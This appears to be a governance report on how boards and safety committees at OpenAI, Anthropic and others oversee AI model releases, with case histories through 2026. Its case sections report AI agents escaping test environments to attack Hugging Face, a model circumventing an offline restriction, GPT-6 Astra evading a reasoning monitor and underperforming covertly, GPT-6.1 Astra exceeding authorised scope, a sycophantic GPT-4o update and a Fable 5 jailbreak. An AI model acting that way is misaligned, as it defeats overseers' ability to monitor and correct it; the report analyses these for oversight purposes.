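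## What makes the reviewers independent and their decision binding

A voting rule protects the public only if directors are free to vote no and management has to obey the result. A director who depends on the company for income or information may find it hard to vote against a release. If management can treat a no vote as advice, it may release the model anyway.

### The members of OpenAI's committee

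OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has five publicly named members. Fortune (2024) listed four when the committee became independent of Sam Altman: Zico Kolter, its chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined them in September 2026.

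OpenAI has two boards, and most of their members are the same people. One governs the OpenAI Foundation and the other governs OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI defends this overlap in *Our structure* as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined the boards in July, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Christiano sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Unless someone has left since, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

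Three of the committee's five members are therefore directors of the company whose models they review. Under Delaware's default rules, three members make a quorum and two votes carry a decision. Unless OpenAI has set stricter rules, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could approve a release with Kolter and Christiano absent.

The overlap also weakens the Foundation's control over the company. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them, but nine of the eleven people who would make that decision also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the reorganisation, pointed out that the Foundation's right to dismiss these directors is not exclusive. Someone else might be able to remove a director who obstructed a launch from the company's board, but that director would keep their seat on the committee because it belongs to the Foundation.

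The two members who don't sit on the company's board are also the two AI researchers. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon and studies how well models withstand attack, as OpenAI noted when it appointed him. Nakasone, who once led US Cyber Command, knows cybersecurity, which is useful when reviewing a model like Astra.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think AI developers, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His percentages are subjective estimates for the whole world, so he could not use them as the probability that a particular model is unsafe. But they suggest he will want stronger safety evidence than a director who considers such a disaster unlikely. He also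 works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

### Who chooses the directors at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's shareholders elect some of its directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority. Anthropic explained the design in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares whose only real use is to elect and remove directors.

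The trustees could replace directors who let the chief executive take too many risks, but the model would probably be released before the new directors had reviewed the safety evidence. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, though the required majority rises as the Trust gains power.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the shareholder votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority in Meta. These founders can replace a director at the next annual meeting, so even a director who meets every formal test of independence may still hesitate to block their product. The internal councils in Google DeepMind's framework are even less independent because their members are employees.

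Meta has a board committee with better protection, although it deals with privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it in a 2019 settlement with the company, then called Facebook. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, only a supermajority of the board can remove them, and an outside assessor reports to them every quarter. A company could copy all three features for a committee that reviews model releases.

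### Pay, shares, time and staff

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier divided the design of such a board into five choices: what it is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. They counted both bodies inside a company and legally separate ones as ethics boards. People inside the company usually see more but are easier to pressure than people outside it. OpenAI's committee falls between the two because it belongs to a separate non-profit, most of whose directors also govern the company.

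The failure of Axon's ethics board shows why reviewers need binding authority as well as independence. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had a board of outside experts. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Within weeks, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The experts were independent enough to vote no, but their vote was only advisory, and their resignations had more effect.

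A reviewer's pay can give them a reason to approve a release. Suppose a director holds $5 million of the company's shares and a delayed launch would cut the share price by 4%. The delay would cost that director $200,000. A director paid only a fixed fee would lose nothing, although the fee could still influence someone who hopes to be reappointed.

The Foundation itself held 26% of OpenAI after the reorganisation, a stake that Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) valued at close to $200 billion. A 4% fall in the share price would reduce its value by about $8 billion, so a director with no shares might still worry that refusing a release would leave the Foundation less money for medical research grants.

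OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that most of its directors would be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But OpenAI's own board decides whether a director meets these criteria. The agreement does not limit safety committee members' earnings or shareholdings. Not For Private Gain objected that most directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI sector. Vélez and Vince, for instance, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Neither is a named member of the safety committee, but both sit on the Foundation board, which gives the committee its authority.

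The committee's members also have other jobs and, as far as the coalition could find, no staff of their own. The coalition cited testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so he may only have been describing who does the technical work. It would be more worrying if the directors also thought oversight was the company's job.

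Under the agreement with California, the company must give the Foundation the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This could give the committee access to the people who ran the tests. But staff on loan from the company would still depend on it for their careers, and the agreement does not expressly let the committee hire its own experts. A budget for outside advice that management could not cut would be a simple remedy.

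### Whether part-time directors can judge the evidence

A vote by directors who meet a few times a year may add little. Even with a budget, they cannot repeat the work of hundreds of specialists, and the people who want the release choose what goes into the board's briefing.

The usual reply is that directors can judge how the company reached its conclusion without redoing the science. They can ask whether staff set the passing scores before the tests, who disagreed, which tests the team dropped and what the external assessors could not see. Boards rely on auditors for accounts in much the same way, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care.

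Directors can also check part of the file themselves. Suppose a safety case makes 40 factual claims and the evidence doesn't support four of them. If a director picks ten claims at random and asks the testers for the underlying data, the chance of finding at least one bad claim is:

1 − C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 70%

As in the voting examples, C counts the possible choices. One bad claim would justify sending the file back. If management chose the ten claims, it could make sure the director found no bad ones.

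The method is much less likely to catch a single decisive error, because a sample of ten from 40 will miss it three times out of four. A sound process also won't reveal a danger nobody in the field has thought of. For those cases the committee needs members or advisers who know the subject well enough to notice what is missing from the file. OpenAI's committee now has two AI researchers and will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The reply therefore works only for a committee that has expert help and evidence that does not pass through management first.

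### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the clearest public statement of the powers of OpenAI's safety committee. The Attorney General and the company signed it on 27 October 2025, when the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation.

The committee stays with the Foundation. It oversees the safety and security practices of the whole enterprise "with respect to model development and deployment", so its remit begins well before a release. Its chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board. The chair may attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and receives whatever safety information management gives the company's directors. If management doesn't tell those directors about a failed test, the chair may not hear about it either.

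The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Management therefore cannot overcome an objection by showing that the model passed every test in the framework. The committee can also use this power on individual models, which goes further than approving general rules for launches.

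The committee's power to halt a release does not require OpenAI to get its approval first. But the memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the contract forbids a launch until the committee consents, directors already have to approve releases, even if OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't say so. If "effective" means only that the committee can object, a launch could still go ahead without the committee's consent. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but has not published it.

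Other evidence is mixed. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", and Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He described one of those powers as the ability to "request delays", which is weaker than requiring them. But he testified in May 2026 that the committee had sometimes delayed models by asking for more data before its "final review". This suggests at least some models reach the committee before launch, though a review need not end in a vote. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

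The memorandum also requires the company's board and the committee to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule removes an ordinary director's strongest legal reason to favour a launch. A director can still argue that the mission itself requires speed, because a less careful rival might otherwise build artificial general intelligence first.

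Delaware's terms are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee as a "critical decision maker" and lists the same power to halt a release. The states differ slightly on who should sit on the boards. Delaware wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. California's text calls for one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano's appointment would not satisfy California's condition.

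These terms bind OpenAI more firmly than a published policy does. The company can rewrite its frameworks, but it can end the memorandum only with the attorney general's written consent, and either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Employees, users and rivals don't have that right, so enforcement depends on the attorney general learning of a breach and choosing to act. The memorandum gives him regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but it does not require the committee to tell him when it has approved or stopped a model.

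The Foundation must also give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. It does not need his consent, although removing the committee's power to halt releases would contradict the promise that the committee will keep it. The Foundation controls the company as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that these shares and the committee's contract would remain in place after a stock-market listing, which the coalition said OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

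### The fourth layer of the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 extended the idea of an independent board committee to five more companies. Mascellino reported that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president and Donald Trump.

The Accord has four layers of controls. First, companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks this. The fourth layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors". According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, this committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the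 company fixes any problems they identify.

This layer is useful mainly because an auditor who reports directly to a board committee can give directors bad news without relying on the chief executive to pass it on.

The fourth layer does not require a vote on releases. The committee's job is to ensure that faults are repaired, and it would have done that job even if the company launched a model in March, received the auditor's report in April and repaired the faults in May. The committee might reasonably insist on a delay, but the company would have to give it the power to impose one.

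The auditors also assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than a release body would consider. A classifier designed to stop 80% of dangerous requests operates as intended when it stops 80%, even if a safe release would need 99%. The committee can therefore receive a clean audit when no one has judged whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In *US AI accord*, Kumari noted that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the commitment morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, and the companies said only that it might "make sense" to turn the measures into law over time.

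OpenAI has since linked its embedded assessments to the Accord. Its safety committee, which existed long before, now receives outside findings. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, though the company may not have created it because of the Accord. Neither step adds a vote on releases.

### What the law requires of directors

American company law makes directors responsible for oversight but does not specify which decisions they must take themselves. Most large American companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. Since the *Caremark* case (1996), courts there have held that directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, so poor judgement alone is not enough.

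In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. In 2021 a Delaware court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 Max crashes, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

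An AI company's directors could meet this duty without voting on each model, by having a committee that receives safety reports and responds to them. But a recorded vote would be good evidence that they had considered the danger, and missing minutes could count against them, as happened at Blue Bell. The duty is also weak protection for the public, because shareholders usually enforce it after a disaster has harmed the company, and any damages go to the company.

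California's SB 53 also lets the developer choose the decision-maker. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, described the requirement in Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it.

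Under SB 53, if a developer's framework required a board committee to approve every model above a threshold, launching one without that approval would break the law. The developer could later remove the requirement, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, so a board vote promised only in its Preparedness Framework might not be enforceable under that law.

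Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties. Neither law requires directors to vote on releases.

The European Code of Practice comes closer to specifying who should oversee the risk. Developers who sign it assign oversight to the board "or another suitable independent body", and day-to-day responsibility to executives and staff. They also promise all these people enough money, information and computing power. The overseers need not decide on each release, but the developer must explain to the EU's AI Office how it decided to go ahead with a model and whether outsiders' views informed the decision. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act behind the Code is law, and the European Commission can fine a developer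 that breaks it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US government also has a voluntary review. An order Trump signed in June 2026 gives officials 30 days with a powerful new model before its release. A May draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump held it back after the industry objected, according to PPC Land. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading developers at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules. Because the government has not published the rulebook, outsiders cannot tell what officials look for. The review does not depend on a board decision, but a committee could make its own approval conditional on seeing the officials' findings.

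| Source of the duty | Must directors decide on a release? | Must the developer record the decision? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The committee can halt a release; an unpublished contract may require its approval | The memorandum does not require it | California's attorney general, in court |
| White House Accord | No | No | Nobody |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | No | No, but missing minutes can count against directors | Usually shareholders, after harm to the company |
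| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | The developer must publish its framework, but need not publish a board's vote | California's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | The developer must publish its framework, but need not publish a board's vote | New York's attorney general |
| European Code of Practice | No, but the board or a similar body must oversee the risk | Yes, in a report to the AI Office | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
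| US pre-release review | No | No known requirement | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, a little over a year after signing the memorandum. No court has yet decided whether the state's claims are true.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could break out of, while telling the public it kept them under strict control. The state claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The state attributes this to a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the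 investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

The Los Angeles Times did not report a direct reply from OpenAI to the suit. The company had earlier called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave. In those statements, OpenAI accepted that the safeguards needed work but did not concede that it had misled anyone or broken the law.

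The complaint's opening paragraphs, which set out the state's main allegations, do not mention the Safety and Security Committee or accuse any director by name. The state does name the Foundation, to which the committee belongs, as a defendant alongside the company. It also quotes a warning about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and attributes it to current and former employees. The words match Christiano's statement on joining the board, so the state is using a committee member's assessment as evidence of the danger.

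Bonta sued under California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He could win without proving that the committee neglected its duties under the memorandum, so the court may never rule on what the "effective approval right" means. But what OpenAI's directors knew about the earlier escapes, and when, could still become an issue if the state seeks the committee's records.

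## Release decisions on record, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders can reconstruct about ten release decisions from company statements, news reports and court testimony. These sources usually describe what the tests found and whether the company released the model, but rarely how the people in charge decided. Most accounts come from people with a stake in how the decision looked, so testimony under oath and admissions that embarrassed the speaker deserve more weight.

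### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. It was a panel of the two companies, not a committee of either company's directors. Microsoft described it in a statement of its safety policies for the British government's AI summit in 2023. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release. For each review, staff prepared files on how they had found, measured and managed the risks. GPT-4 was among the models reviewed.

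Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without the panel's approval (Kevin Roose, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, 2024). He had heard this from others. He said the panel learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the system more widely.

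Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the panel had not reviewed them beforehand, although the panel approved them later. Because this admission went against Microsoft's interests, the lack of prior review is the best-established fact in the episode.

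Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the Indian test in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She did not think the model had been very dangerous, but she thought the company needed to get used to following its safety procedures before its models became more powerful.

OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), Altman had not brought it up, and an employee stopped a director after a long board meeting to ask whether they knew about it.

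The same winter, the directors discussed three controversial additions to GPT-4. Hagey reports that Altman told them the joint panel had approved them all. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In The New Yorker in 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz identified two features that lacked approval. One let customers fine-tune the model, and the other let it act as a personal assistant. The two accounts are consistent, but neither reproduces the panel's records, so readers have to rely on people's memories of them.

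A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition shown at the Musk trial that Altman had told her the legal department did not think a new model needed to go to the panel. She said Altman's statement was untrue. Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reports that the company's top lawyer denied giving that advice.

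OpenAI interprets these events differently. In March 2024 it published the findings of the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated Altman's brief removal. The firm concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. That finding concerns the directors' motives and does not establish whether the panel had cleared the features.

The panel's judgement also looks doubtful in the one early release that Microsoft said the panel had approved. Microsoft opened the new Bing to the public in February 2023 and revealed in March that it ran on GPT-4. Within days, users found that in long conversations the chatbot could become hostile or declare its love for them. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five exchanges. A tester could have found this problem by talking to the model for longer, and the trial in India had already produced complaints.

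### GPT-4o and its later update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Employees later complained to the Washington Post that the team testing the model for catastrophic risks had to fit its tests into one week. A member of that team agreed that this was a poor way to work but said they had finished the tests.

OpenAI published the results in August with the model's system card. Its Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4o as low risk in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and as borderline medium in persuasion. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium risk or below, so GPT-4o passed. Nobody has since shown that the ratings were wrong.

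A good result from a short test is weak evidence because some dangers take a long time to find. In April 2025, a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The staff testing GPT-4o would have missed any danger that took that long to find.

No committee of directors reviewed the launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee 15 days later. The full board already had the power to reverse management's decision, but no published account describes the directors considering it.

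On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In its account of the failure, the company said that some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but it had no specific test for flattery.

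OpenAI conceded that this had been the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. The case shows how a rule that counts only measured results can lead a company to dismiss a correct warning as an impression. The release was also an update to an existing model, so a body that reviewed only new models would not have considered it. OpenAI did not mention any review by its directors.

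### The review of o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. Four days later, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the results of o1's safety evaluations and the criteria it had used to judge whether the model was fit for launch. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment. This was OpenAI's first public statement that the committee had reviewed a particular model.

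OpenAI stated in the summary it published with the o1 system card that the Safety Advisory Group, the committee and the board had reviewed the evaluation and "approved o1's release". This is the only case here in which a company said that its directors approved a named model.

The review still falls short of a documented vote. OpenAI published no date, tally or minutes, and it did not say whether the launch would have stopped if the directors had withheld their approval. Altman was probably still on the committee at the time, because OpenAI announced the review in the same post that made the committee independent of him. The directors looked at both the criteria and the results, but OpenAI did not say which they saw first. If they approved the criteria only after seeing the results, the criteria could not have constrained them much.

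Since then the committee has said little about individual models. In 2025 the Associated Press asked its chair, Zico Kolter, whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential, according to Fortune. He did say that its remit covers harm to users' mental health as well as catastrophic risks. He later testified that the committee had delayed some models by asking for more data, but the published reports of his testimony do not include their names. The committee may therefore have had an undisclosed role in some of the releases described below.

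### Two launches that the US government interrupted

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was significantly more capable than the company's earlier releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic's policy gives release decisions to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. No account of the launch cited here describes a vote by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

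Three days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Claude Mythos 5, the model behind it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to block foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using the models. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone.

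The order was based on a jailbreak, according to the law firm Steptoe. Someone had got Fable 5 to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. That is a fairly modest result, since defenders also want the model to point out flaws. It would undermine Anthropic's decision if the executives had relied on nobody finding a working jailbreak, because someone found one within three days. In public, however, Anthropic warned that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks was "probably impossible", as Dawn reported. If the executives held that view, they had accepted that jailbreaks would turn up, and they disagreed with the government about how much harm one could do.

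The order's form fits neither view well. A jailbreak works for Americans and foreigners alike, so a restriction based on nationality would not have stopped an American from misusing the model. The government apparently used the export law it had, which was not written to judge safeguards.

It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Steptoe reports that in return Anthropic agreed to search for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested the company's new safety filter. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had widened the filter's safety margin for flagging requests and had warned that the filter would block more harmless ones during ordinary coding.

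Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 twice, the second time with a stricter balance between false approval and false refusal. The second release shows that a stricter filter was available within three weeks. It does not prove that the first filter was too lax, because Anthropic had to satisfy the government to get its product back. If directors had voted on the first release, they could have asked why management did not want to wait for the stricter filter.

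Officials had the same concern about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its public launch. According to Dawn, OpenAI delayed the launch in June at the government's request and in the meantime offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners whose details it shared with the authorities. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the restriction as the government's decision. The two descriptions may both be accurate, because OpenAI had just seen a rival lose a product overnight and had good reason to treat a request as an order.

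The Commerce Department then approved a broad launch after further testing, according to an unnamed source quoted by Axios and cited by Dawn. Neither the department nor the White House commented. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July. Nobody has published what the extra tests measured or what result would have prevented the launch. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had already decided that its safeguards were sufficient when the request arrived. If it had, the government overruled that decision for a few weeks before accepting it.

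Later the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, took part, together with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, where Sol ran without the protections that apply when customers use it. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes those protections would have prevented the attack. The government officials who cleared Sol had considered its public use, and their review did not cover this internal testing.

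The two launches differ mainly in timing. Anthropic's customers had begun to rely on Fable 5 when it became unavailable, while OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model they had never used. An outside reviewer does less damage by acting before launch, though neither company could have known in advance what standard it had to meet. Even after Fable 5 returned, *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) called American AI policy "still a mess".

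### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned in August 2026 that Astra might have a Critical cyber capability, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day. It paused work that fell short of its stricter security rules, isolated the test environments and encrypted the model's weights. OpenAI took these steps without requiring proof that Astra was dangerous, and put the burden of proof on continuing the work.

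It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It launched Astra 27 days after the warning.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This was the ordinary procedure under the Preparedness Framework.

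It is uncertain whether the board's committee also acted. A week after the launch, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), relaying a TechCrunch article, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, but it did not report that the committee had used this power. The OpenAI Foundation says only that the committee "provides governance" over safety practices. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

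The system card makes the evidence easier to judge than the earlier posts did because it reports how the safeguards performed together, which a refusal rate alone cannot show. When testers tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks against the protected model, none led to a working exploit on ExploitBench. Four private firms, which had more information than an ordinary attacker would, found no new jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. The company put fixes in place and was still testing them at launch.

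Irregular, an outside security firm, saw less capability in Astra than OpenAI's own experts did. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI designated the model Critical, the more cautious reading of the mixed evidence.

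The monitoring results were worse, and they affect how far all the other results can be trusted. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI's findings that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology or the High level in AI self-improvement depend partly on the assumption that Astra was trying to do well.

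OpenAI's main reassurance was that Astra evaded monitors largely when testers told it to, but one experiment weakens this. Researchers instructed the model to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra then wrote down much less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed attacks that it had always caught before. A second monitor, which could also see the model's actions, still caught every attack. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the second kind of monitor was essential to the release and ask where it was missing. The system card describes some of these gaps. OpenAI does not apply the monitoring to one of its older interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, the monitoring can raise an alarm in some cases but cannot pause the conversation.

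The British AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, also found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent. It therefore made no claim about whether evasion would succeed, and OpenAI released the model without that result.

The restriction on advanced cyber functions greatly reduced what the public version would do. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for vetted defenders. Executives who considered the evidence too weak to approve release to one group of users could still approve release to the other. They appear to have done so, since Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)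 reports that the limits and the Critical designation were announced together.

On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Later that month the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had reported that Astra was the better of the two at staying within its authorised scope. The tests were different, so both results can be true. The system card addition and the Institute's finding suggest that OpenAI's tests could not fully support its 1 September description of Astra as the "most aligned model to date".

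### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised and accurately reporting what it had done, according to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

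Mint adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI has not published the scores.

Jain also described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Developers want a model that keeps working when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra did this better than earlier models, but the same persistence can lead a model to exceed limits it should have observed. The company decided that the gain in persistence did not justify the weaker adherence to limits, though it had not found that the model failed in general.

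Nobody has said what the "bar" was or when OpenAI set it. The word suggests a standard set beforehand, which would be good evidence that OpenAI's safety checks can stop a release. If staff had written down a maximum rate of unauthorised actions and the model exceeded it, the result decided the matter. If executives looked at the results and were uneasy, they might have launched the model on the same evidence in a less eventful month than September. A different model had got around its offline restriction during training on 20 September, and OpenAI had paused much of its work with its most capable models. The announcement came the day before both OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting with the leaders of the main AI companies.

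These circumstances do not make the decision insincere. OpenAI gave up a flagship product without being ordered to, for safety reasons that outsiders could not have discovered on their own.

The reports attribute the decision to the company. Jain explained it, but no report identifies Jain, Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee as the decision-maker. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) described the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and gave OpenAI credit for it, but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The Fable 5 case partly counters this argument, because the government made the decision there and the result was an abrupt shutdown under a law made for another purpose. Jackson's argument supports a public standard better than it supports the kind of intervention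 seen in June.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Had the company published the bar that GPT-6.1 missed, outsiders could check whether its successor cleared the same one.

### How the cases compare

The table sorts the ten decisions by what happened at the point of release. In the third column, "none shown" means the published accounts discussed here do not describe directors acting on the release. The directors may still have acted in private.

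| Decision | Who decided, as far as is known | Part played by directors | What happened at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft | None shown; OpenAI's directors learned of it afterwards | Bypassed |
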